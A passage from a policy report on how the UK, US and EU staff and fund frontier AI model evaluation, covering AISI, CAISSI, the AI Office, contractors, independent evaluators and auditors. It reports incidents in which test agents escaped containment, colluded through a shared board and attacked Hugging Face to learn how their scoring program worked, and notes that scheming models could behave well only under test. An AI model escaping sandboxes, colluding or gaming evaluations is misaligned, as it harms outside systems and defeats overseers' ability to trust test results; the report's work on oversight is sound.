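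The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee has also complained about access to AISI. In July 2026 it asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the institute did not answer until September and then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne, who chairs the committee, called this unacceptable for a public institution. The break-up of DSIT and a change of director during that period may explain the delay. But a staff recruited for research skill also needs people who know how to deal with Parliament, and a traditional corps is good at producing them.

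### Containment as a separate skill

AISI's experts did not prevent the July 2026 incident, in which agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet. They could build the test and get strong performance from the model, but they relied on an outdated judgement of the risk.

AISI's hiring process, as it describes it, might not select people who would have caught this. A coding test shows whether candidates can build an agent, and an interview can show how they think about research, but neither easily shows whether they will stop a promising experiment to check whether last year's safety assumptions still hold. People learn that habit by working somewhere that insists on it. Naval Reactors did so through common training and by making engineers earn the authority to sign. AISI's staff come from universities, intelligence agencies and technology companies, each with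 its own idea of what counts as careful.

In a summer notice, AISI sought researchers with ideas for controlling future agents and for working out why an agent had misbehaved. It expected to need these skills more than a year later. The notice was for people who did not fit any of its existing teams, so AISI seems to accept that its research plan does not yet fully cover the problem.

Common training would help with containment, which may be the clearest gap in the British model that a corps could fill. But AISI could teach its existing experts a shared routine in a few weeks, covering who must approve internet access, what evidence they need, and why they must approve it again for each new model. A government could therefore get this benefit without binding anyone to a decade of service.

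## The United States: a small AI testing centre and plans for a corps

Most leading frontier developers are American, yet the US government spends far less on testing their models than Britain does. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it took its present name in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump had by then started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

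### Money, staff and access

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. With the loan included, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

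Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that refers to AISI's whole staff of about 200, CAISI has fewer than 70 people. Its budget could not support many more. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the $10 million appropriation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is the centre's head of AI safety. Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

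CAISI also has good access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes these as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

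The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The taskforce is a sensible way for a small centre to use expertise it cannot afford to hire, such as knowledge of weapons. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no more power than AISI to make a developer fix a fault or delay a release.

### From April to June 2026

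In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISSI's director. The White House pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February, after it refused to loosen safeguards on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A government that wants up-to-date elicitation skills will often have to hire someone from a frontier developer. If it later falls out with that company, it may no longer trust the person it hired. One advantage of a corps is that its state-trained evaluators would not have come from a developer.

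Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over. The Commerce Department announced the three testing agreements on 5 May, but the announcement had disappeared from its website by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

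Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISSI kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given work that CAISSI was already doing to a new group.

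CAISI has good reasons to keep some test results secret, especially those that describe a working attack. But a complete halt to publishing means outside researchers cannot check its methods and businesses cannot use its findings to protect themselves. It probably also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations by publishing and government already asks them to accept lower pay. The EIS, by contrast, requires its officers to write a paper for a scientific journal.

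### The decisions about Mythos and Fable

Later in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he lifted them because the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

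CAISSI is part of Lutnick's department and seems to have tested the blocked model a few days before the order. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic. Yet Transformer found that the centre had only a minor role in the decision. It describes people close to the president competing for influence, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. CAISSI had an equally minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

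Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and most of these discussions were private, so CAISSI's test may have mattered more than outsiders can tell. Lutnick may have used CAISSI's advice when he decided that Anthropic had done enough, but no law required him or anyone else to ask for that advice or follow it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors work for the agency that can close a reactor. CAISSI's evaluators had no such power behind them and could only hope that somebody in the White House would read their results. A corps would have given CAISSI more evaluators, but it would not have obliged officials to consider their findings.

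Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that AISI did more useful work, but the evidence is weak, because CAISI may have reported faults privately or found them in classified tests that the companies could not mention.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to complain about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted Congress to write the testing process into law. By then the White House had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for, but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later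 declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

### A vacant directorship and a line to the White House

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISSI. Fall's resignation became public the same month, about three months after he had started. His departure left the centre without a permanent leader (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration gave no reason for it. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also run CAISSI since then.

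By November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously. The centre had also lost other staff and was still not publishing. Critics fear the White House could alter or play down findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

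The supporters have a reasonable case, since Britain's AISI owes a good deal of its influence to its links with the prime minister's office. But AISI publishes many of its test results, so outsiders might notice if a minister pressed it to soften them. CAISI now has similarly close political ties without that check. It also has less protection than Naval Reactors, whose director serves a fixed eight-year term.

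### The bills in Congress

The House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, and the bill has support from both parties. Sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, it would define CAISSI's duties in law so that a later administration could not easily abolish the centre or quietly give its work to someone else. It would also set CAISSI's funding at $20 million a year and commission a study on moving it out of NIST.

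At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it could use more money. He said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation able to attract talented people for "tours of duty". He would therefore bring in experts for a few years, as AISI does, rather than train them.

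When the committee worked on the bill in June, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISSI would need. Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that stopped the committee from authorising more than $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects $20 million to let the centre do roughly what it does now, but a little better.

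Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have authorised the full $100 million. It would also have moved CAISSI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. The draft stalled because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee vote in late August, when a Democratic member wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November CAISSI's allocation was still $10 million.

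An extra $90 million would raise CAISSI's budget slightly above AISI's current one. The money could pay for several hundred evaluators at the illustrative cost above, but the United States would first have to find them. Over the past five years, American officials and researchers have proposed several plans for bringing technical people into government.

### An academy, a hiring surge and a reserve

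The plan closest to a traditional corps came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report in March 2021, the commission proposed a United States Digital Service Academy, modelled on the military academies. Students would take a free degree in a technical subject, with internships in government and industry, and would then have to work as civil servants for five years. The commission also proposed a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year.

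Congress created neither of them. An academy would also have been slow. If it had opened in 2023 with a four-year degree, its first students would graduate in 2027, and those who wanted to evaluate AI would have started their courses before most of today's testing methods existed. Its main advantage would have been that it could start security clearances early and plan first posts. As CyberCorps shows, that advantage would have depended heavily on agencies keeping those posts open.

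The Biden administration chose to hire people who were already trained. Its AI talent surge, which began with an executive order in October 2023, encouraged agencies to use faster hiring procedures for AI specialists. The White House set an early goal of 100 recruits by the summer of 2024. Agencies hired about 250 in the first year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI. The recruits, including those in the Department of Homeland Security's "AI Corps", took ordinary federal jobs at federal pay rates, with no common training and no special duty to stay.

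Another idea is to leave experts in their existing jobs and call on them in an emergency. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of specialists from different sectors who would already hold security clearances. It is based on the finding that most people with the relevant skills work outside government, in companies, universities, non-profit groups and federally sponsored research centres. The paper describes seven possible crises, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Federal hiring usually takes months, which is too slow for a crisis like that, where days matter.

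A reserve would keep its members' skills fresh at little cost to the state, because they would use those skills in their daily work. It would be less useful for routine testing. CAISI has to evaluate new models throughout the year, and a tester who turns up only in an emergency will not know what went wrong in the last tests. Reservists from a frontier developer would also have to stand aside if the emergency involved their employer's model, even though their knowledge would be most useful then.

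### US Tech Force after its first year

OPM, the federal personnel agency, launched the largest of these programmes, US Tech Force, in December 2025. It wanted to recruit about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, to work in federal agencies for one to two years. At the launch it advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Members can apply for other federal jobs afterwards or leave for industry.

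Private companies provide much of Tech Force's training. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists 37 of them, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They offer courses, help members find jobs after their service and nominate some of their own employees as managers. An AI evaluation corps would need this kind of help with its curriculum, and Tech Force shows that companies will provide it. But the companies have their own interests in taking part, since they sell software to the government and get an early look at promising recruits.

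Tech Force has some features of a corps. OPM recruits and assesses the candidates centrally, and members join for a fixed term. But each agency decides whom to hire, what work to give them and how to pay for them. LawAI compares this with the Presidential Management Fellows, an older scheme for graduates that the government closed in 2025. OPM chose the finalists there too, but on average half of them never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and they were slow to make offers.

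Recruitment to Tech Force has been slower than OPM hoped. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, and by mid-April OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates. In May agencies had hired about 200, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. About 60 were in post by June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that on 17 November Scott Kupor, OPM's director, put the number at "just about 500", half the goal for the first cohort. OPM still says it will reach 1,000.

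Tech Force found 500 engineers in eleven months, which is respectable by federal standards. The surge took a year to find half as many, and the U.S. Digital Corps, another programme for young technologists, had only 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. But according to OPM, the government had lost more than 16,500 people from IT jobs since Trump took office, and Tech Force has replaced about 3% of them.

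It is not clear whether any of the 500 evaluate frontier models. The programme's published list of projects includes deploying AI, building applications and modernising data, but LawAI notes that it does not include evaluation. The Pentagon's version also concentrates on getting AI into use. *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes it as operating under Tech Force, and *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that its young recruits serve for two years. A separate programme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, sent two of its 17 new members to NIST in 2026, but they may not be working for CAISI.

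LawAI argues that Tech Force should add evaluation to its work. It thinks evaluation would attract strong candidates because it involves national security and such work is hard to find outside government. Recruitment tracks for particular departments may soon make it easy to add evaluation. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Kupor is planning these tracks, and NASA has had its own since March. Kupor also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy, so he is well placed to set up a track for CAISSI.

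Money would be the obstacle. If CAISSI took 30 recruits a year for two years each, it would have 60 at a time, which might double its staff. At $175,000 each, their salaries would total $10.5 million a year, more than the centre's total funding from Congress. Agencies pay Tech Force members out of their own budgets, so even if OPM found the recruits, CAISSI could not afford them. The recruits would also need supervisors, and the centre has few experienced evaluators to spare.

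### Pay limits, slow hiring and weak job protection

The law limits what CAISSI can pay. Most federal professionals are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, whose top salary is tied to the pay of senior political appointees and is a little under $200,000. That is close to what AISI's best-paid technical experts earn, so the limit does not explain why CAISSI is so much smaller than AISI, but it does prevent CAISSI from matching a frontier developer's offer.

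Agencies can usually offer recruits an incentive of up to 25% of a year's salary for each year they promise to stay, and someone who leaves early may have to repay part of it. Agencies can also repay up to $10,000 a year of an employee's student loans in return for at least three years' service. American law therefore already allows a small service obligation, which CAISSI could use without waiting for Congress to create a corps, though it would need a budget for the incentives.

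Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. Tech Force uses an exception called Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the formal rating and ranking of applicants. Bringing recruits on board after they are chosen still takes a long time, according to Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, wrote in August that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring harder for Tech Force. His agency then temporarily placed him on leave, which may make other officials less willing to explain what is slowing recruitment.

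Security clearances, which staff need for CAISI's classified tests, typically take another two to six months, sometimes longer. That uses up a large part of a two-year term. LawAI suggests that agencies make more use of interim clearances, which let people start work before the final decision if the first checks raise no concerns. The government can also move much faster when it wants to, and has cleared some political appointees within days.

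New recruits are also easy to dismiss. The mass dismissals of probationary employees in February 2025, which nearly ended the fellowships of first-year EIS officers, also affected the Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. Schedule A employees who are not veterans generally have to serve two years before they can appeal against a dismissal, so most Tech Force members would finish their terms before they gained this right. That matters more for evaluators than for people who modernise databases, because an evaluator may have to report something that a minister or a large company does not want to hear. A longer term would protect evaluators better and give them more time to learn.

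### Shares in the companies under test

Federal employees may not work on matters that could affect their own finances, and they generally may not take pay from an outside employer for their government work. These rules are awkward for people from technology companies, who receive much of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. If the government requires employees to sell shares, they can usually postpone the tax on the gain. But they cannot sell shares that have not vested, and an engineer who leaves a company for a two-year government tour may lose them.

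Tech Force has a partial solution for the managers it borrows from industry, who take unpaid leave from their companies and keep their unvested shares. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets federal law for the executive branch, has approved the arrangement. In May, about 15 of these managers were waiting for a suitable agency.

The arrangement would work badly at CAISSI. A manager on leave from OpenAI could safely help the housing department replace its old computer systems, but should not evaluate an OpenAI model while holding OpenAI shares and planning to return. Assigning that person to Anthropic's models would not solve the problem, because a damaging report on a competitor could also raise the value of the shares. CAISSI would have to require people from frontier developers to give up their holdings, as Ian Hogarth did at AISI.

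## Contractors, independent evaluators and auditors

A government that cannot hire or train enough evaluators can buy tests from a contractor, sponsor a privately run laboratory, rely on independent evaluators (non-governmental bodies that test AI systems they did not build) or require developers to hire auditors. Most of these arrangements take months to set up, whereas a corps takes years. They differ in who pays the evaluator, who provides access to the model and who controls the findings.

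| Arrangement | Who pays | Who provides access | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Government | Developer, sometimes under legal compulsion | Government, if the contract says so |
| Joint research agreement | Each partner covers its own costs | Developer, or anyone if the model is public | The partners, as agreed |
| Sponsored laboratory | Government | Developer | Government and the laboratory |
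| Independent evaluator | Donors, investors or the developer | Developer | Evaluator, within the developer's confidentiality terms |
| Embedded evaluator | Still under discussion | Developer | Still under discussion |
| Licensed auditor | Usually the developer | Developer, as the law requires | Developer, and anyone the law entitles to see them |

### The European Commission as a buyer

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, request access to those models and evaluate them. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a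 model or withdraw it from the European market, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Published counts of the team that oversees the most capable models range from about 35 to 38, though AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* describes its 38 as additional staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole office has about 145 people and predicts that work on the most capable models will need more than 150. It attributes the slow hiring mainly to the EU's rigid pay scales. The team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent his Commission career on telecommunications and technology funding, but tportal reports that he has no direct experience in AI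 safety.

The Commission therefore buys in some of its expertise. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance in six lots. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser to companies that bid for EU contracts, listed the sums:

- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- €2 million for cyberattacks
- €1.8 million for loss of control over AI
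- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation
- €1.2 million for social risks such as discrimination
- €1.08 million for software to test agents

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, also gives a total of €9.08 million, but a listing of the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tender shows €9.33 million. AISI spends more than either amount in two months.

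The European Commission's tender text, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires the contractors who study particular risks to describe how a model might cause harm, propose thresholds for concern, adapt public tests and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They must also brief officials on new models and run difficult evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not do before. Any new tests they develop will be private to the Commission, which is sensible because developers could train their models on a published test.

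FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the group that won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk, as FAR.AI's partners, along with three subcontractors. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers, won the work on social risks. FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

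FAR.AI announced its win about seven months after the Commission invited bids, so the Commission got specialists much faster than any training course could have supplied them. But it did not get many. The first lot pays six organisations €600,000 a year between them for three years. That would pay three or four engineers at AISI's top rate, with nothing left for computing or overheads. The contract can produce good test designs and occasional evaluations, but it cannot support a permanent team to test each new model.

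Governments may also hire the same few suppliers. SecureBio (2026) describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre. Both governments benefit from what SecureBio has already learned, but they may also both miss a danger that it overlooks.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the requests asked about security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the law lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself and appoint independent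 experts to help, even if the developer would rather not share the model. This puts the AI Office in a better position than AISI, but the same three dozen or so officials would have to choose the experts, decide what to test and defend the findings against the developer's engineers.

### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

CAISSI obtained a chemistry test, DualChem, through a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers. In this kind of agreement, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and knowledge but not money, so CAISSI did not buy the test. Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

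DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same procedure can often make a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best got about 67%. Chance would shift a score on 600 questions by about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the best models' lead on this test. Models also tended to answer questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

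Deciding what a score of 67% means for public safety is much harder. A correct answer is dangerous only if a novice can use it, which depends on equipment, ingredients and practical skill that a written test does not measure. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The government needs chemists to do this.

Fenkell also stressed keeping models from seeing the questions in advance, so it matters who owns the company that holds the questions. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after Scale announced its partnership with the government. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen DualChem's questions. A government that relies on a private company's secret test should still check who has access to it, and check again if the company's ownership changes.

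### Laboratories that can pay more than the civil service

The United States has long been able to fund technical staff outside federal pay limits through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are laboratories that a university, non-profit or company runs under a long government contract. The California Institute of Technology, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Staff work for the operator, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. The government caps how much of each contractor employee's salary it will reimburse, but in 2024 that cap was above $600,000, about three times the top of the main federal pay scale.

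*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes an FFRDC for AI under the Commerce Department. The federation estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and that senior researchers there earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could match the pay of new PhDs but probably not that of senior researchers, which would be about $1 million. The federation hopes that freedom to choose important problems and publish the results would make up some of the difference, noting that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay.

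The federation suggests either a prototype with dozens of staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or a larger version comparable to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Setting one up takes about 18 months. Commerce announced its plan for a cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and chose MITRE, a non-profit, to run it in September 2014. Over 18 months, frontier developers would probably replace their leading models several times, but the laboratory would still open before a new academy could graduate its first class.

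American law requires a department creating an FFRDC to show that no existing organisation meets its needs and that it has enough expertise of its own to evaluate the new laboratory. The second requirement implies that a sponsor needs its own experts to supervise the laboratory's experts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes enlarging CAISI to between 80 and 150 technical staff. It estimates that this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The plan includes a small but very secure computing centre, because some tests require a full copy of the model, which a foreign government might try to steal. Without such a centre, evaluators have to work on the developer's machines.

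The FFRDC proposal would combine the two ideas by having an enlarged CAISSI oversee the laboratory. That is probably better than choosing one of them, because the laboratory could pay for scarce skills while officials kept the ability to judge its work. The government would have to limit its supervision, though. When the Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, critics complained of micromanagement.

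### METR, Apollo Research and Irregular

Independent evaluators are funded in different ways. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, relies on donations. It has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, tests models for paying developers and announced $80 million from investors in September 2025. Apollo Research, based in London, looks mainly for scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from the people in charge of it. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating that company.

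Apollo's rule deals with individuals' conflicts of interest, but an organisation can have them too. An evaluator with three or four large customers, all of them developers, could lose much of its income over one harsh report. An evaluator funded by donations avoids this problem, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how useful an independent evaluator can be. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reported that month that they had done it to cheat on their evaluation. In August METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About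 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

Testers therefore could not prevent a repeat just by storing the answers elsewhere, because agents could still probe the scoring program. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack, and few governments have people who could analyse so many agent records that quickly. However, the records came from OpenAI's own systems, so METR needed the company's cooperation to do the work.

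Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have more access. It argues that testing a finished model is not enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should also examine how the developer trained it, including earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit. But the argument is sound, because a model that has learned to behave well during tests could pass every test an outsider gives it, including AISI's.

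Running tests can also cause harm. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as AsiaOne reported. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. AISI's own incident that month shows that government evaluators make similar mistakes, so bringing the work in-house would not remove the danger.

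Outside testing adds a risk, though, because when one company supplies the model and another builds the test, each may assume that the other has blocked internet access. A government that pays for such a test should name the person who must check the network before every run. It should also plan for interruptions in testing. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The precaution was reasonable, but a government that depended on those evaluations would have had to wait for the company to restart them.

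### Evaluators inside the developer

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, describes embedded evaluators as outsiders with "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could therefore see much of what Apollo wants outsiders to see, including models a company uses internally and never releases.

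In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company, according to the news agency ANI. Much of the public discussion since then has been about the terms of embedding. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions, and Apollo its own principles. The AI Office plans a workshop for January 2027.

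Much remains unsettled. In its questions for the workshop, the AI Office asks whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, whether they should be told about new training methods, and whether they should stay permanently or visit for fixed periods. It also asks what they may publish, and on what grounds a developer could delay or remove part of a report.

The right to publish is probably the most important of these. Suppose an evaluator asks to see the records of a worrying incident and the developer refuses. If the evaluator can publish the refusal, governments will know which incident to investigate. Otherwise, the developer can advertise that it has independent evaluators on site while keeping the most important evidence from them. NRC resident inspectors, by contrast, have a legal right to see a plant's records.

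Embedding also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent, since they would spend every day with the people whose work they judge. The AI Office is considering rotation and cooling-off periods, which would stop evaluators from moving straight to certain jobs. Both measures would require more evaluators. Placing two people at each of five developers would take ten experienced evaluators at a time, and their replacements would come from the same small group that AISI and the AI Office want to hire from.

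### Licensed auditors

Some legislators want AI developers to hire safety auditors, much as companies hire accountants to audit their finances. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer some protection against lawsuits over harm its model caused. Such protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The attorney general would need technical staff to notice if a certifier's standards slipped.

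Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, the same year. As introduced, it would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit required by state law. The agency would have published the list of auditors and taken reports of misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who did a bad audit, but enrolment does not show that an auditor can get a model's best performance in a test.

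The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor's findings.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the AI Office's plan to measure auditors' quality directly by scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan in July 2026. Evaluators would need to understand the risk in question, be skilled in testing, and be free of the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. According to the Commission's *Call for participants*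 (2026), these requirements apply to evaluators whom developers engage, and separate rules cover the experts the Commission appoints.

Financial independence is difficult if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

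A legislature could use the same arrangement for AI by collecting fees from developers and having an agency assign the auditors. Measuring smoke is simpler than evaluating a model, though. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same reading with the same instruments. To repeat an AI evaluation, an agency would need access to the model and people who could run the test.

### Why the buyer needs experts

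Contractors can start within months, and independent bodies already have some of the people whom governments struggle to hire on civil service pay. A government can also end a contract when its needs change, whereas a corps has to find work for its members for years. But most outside evaluators depend on developers for access, and many depend on them for income. The European approach reduces that dependence because the Commission pays its contractors and has a legal right to examine the models.

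A government that contracts out evaluations still needs judgement that it can't easily buy. Before the work starts, it has to decide which threat matters and which bidder understands that threat. Once the results arrive, it has to work out whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation, because even an honest contractor may not know.

AISI is a good example of an expert buyer. In October 2024 it started a contract, advertised at up to £5.3 million, for a supplier to run a fund that would buy outside evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025). It received 18 bids for a research partner on cyberattacks and autonomous AI (Find a Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). Another Find a Tender notice lists £400,000 for a set of automated chemistry and biology tests. AISI's staff build similar tests, so they can see when a bidder has underestimated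 the work. Similar in-house expertise has long let Naval Reactors control much larger contractors.

Instead of building its own expert team, a government could hire a second contractor to check the first. This would cost less and would catch some errors. But if the two contractors disagreed, an official would have to decide which was right. The field is also so small that they might share staff, methods or customers, and they might agree because both had used the same faulty public test.

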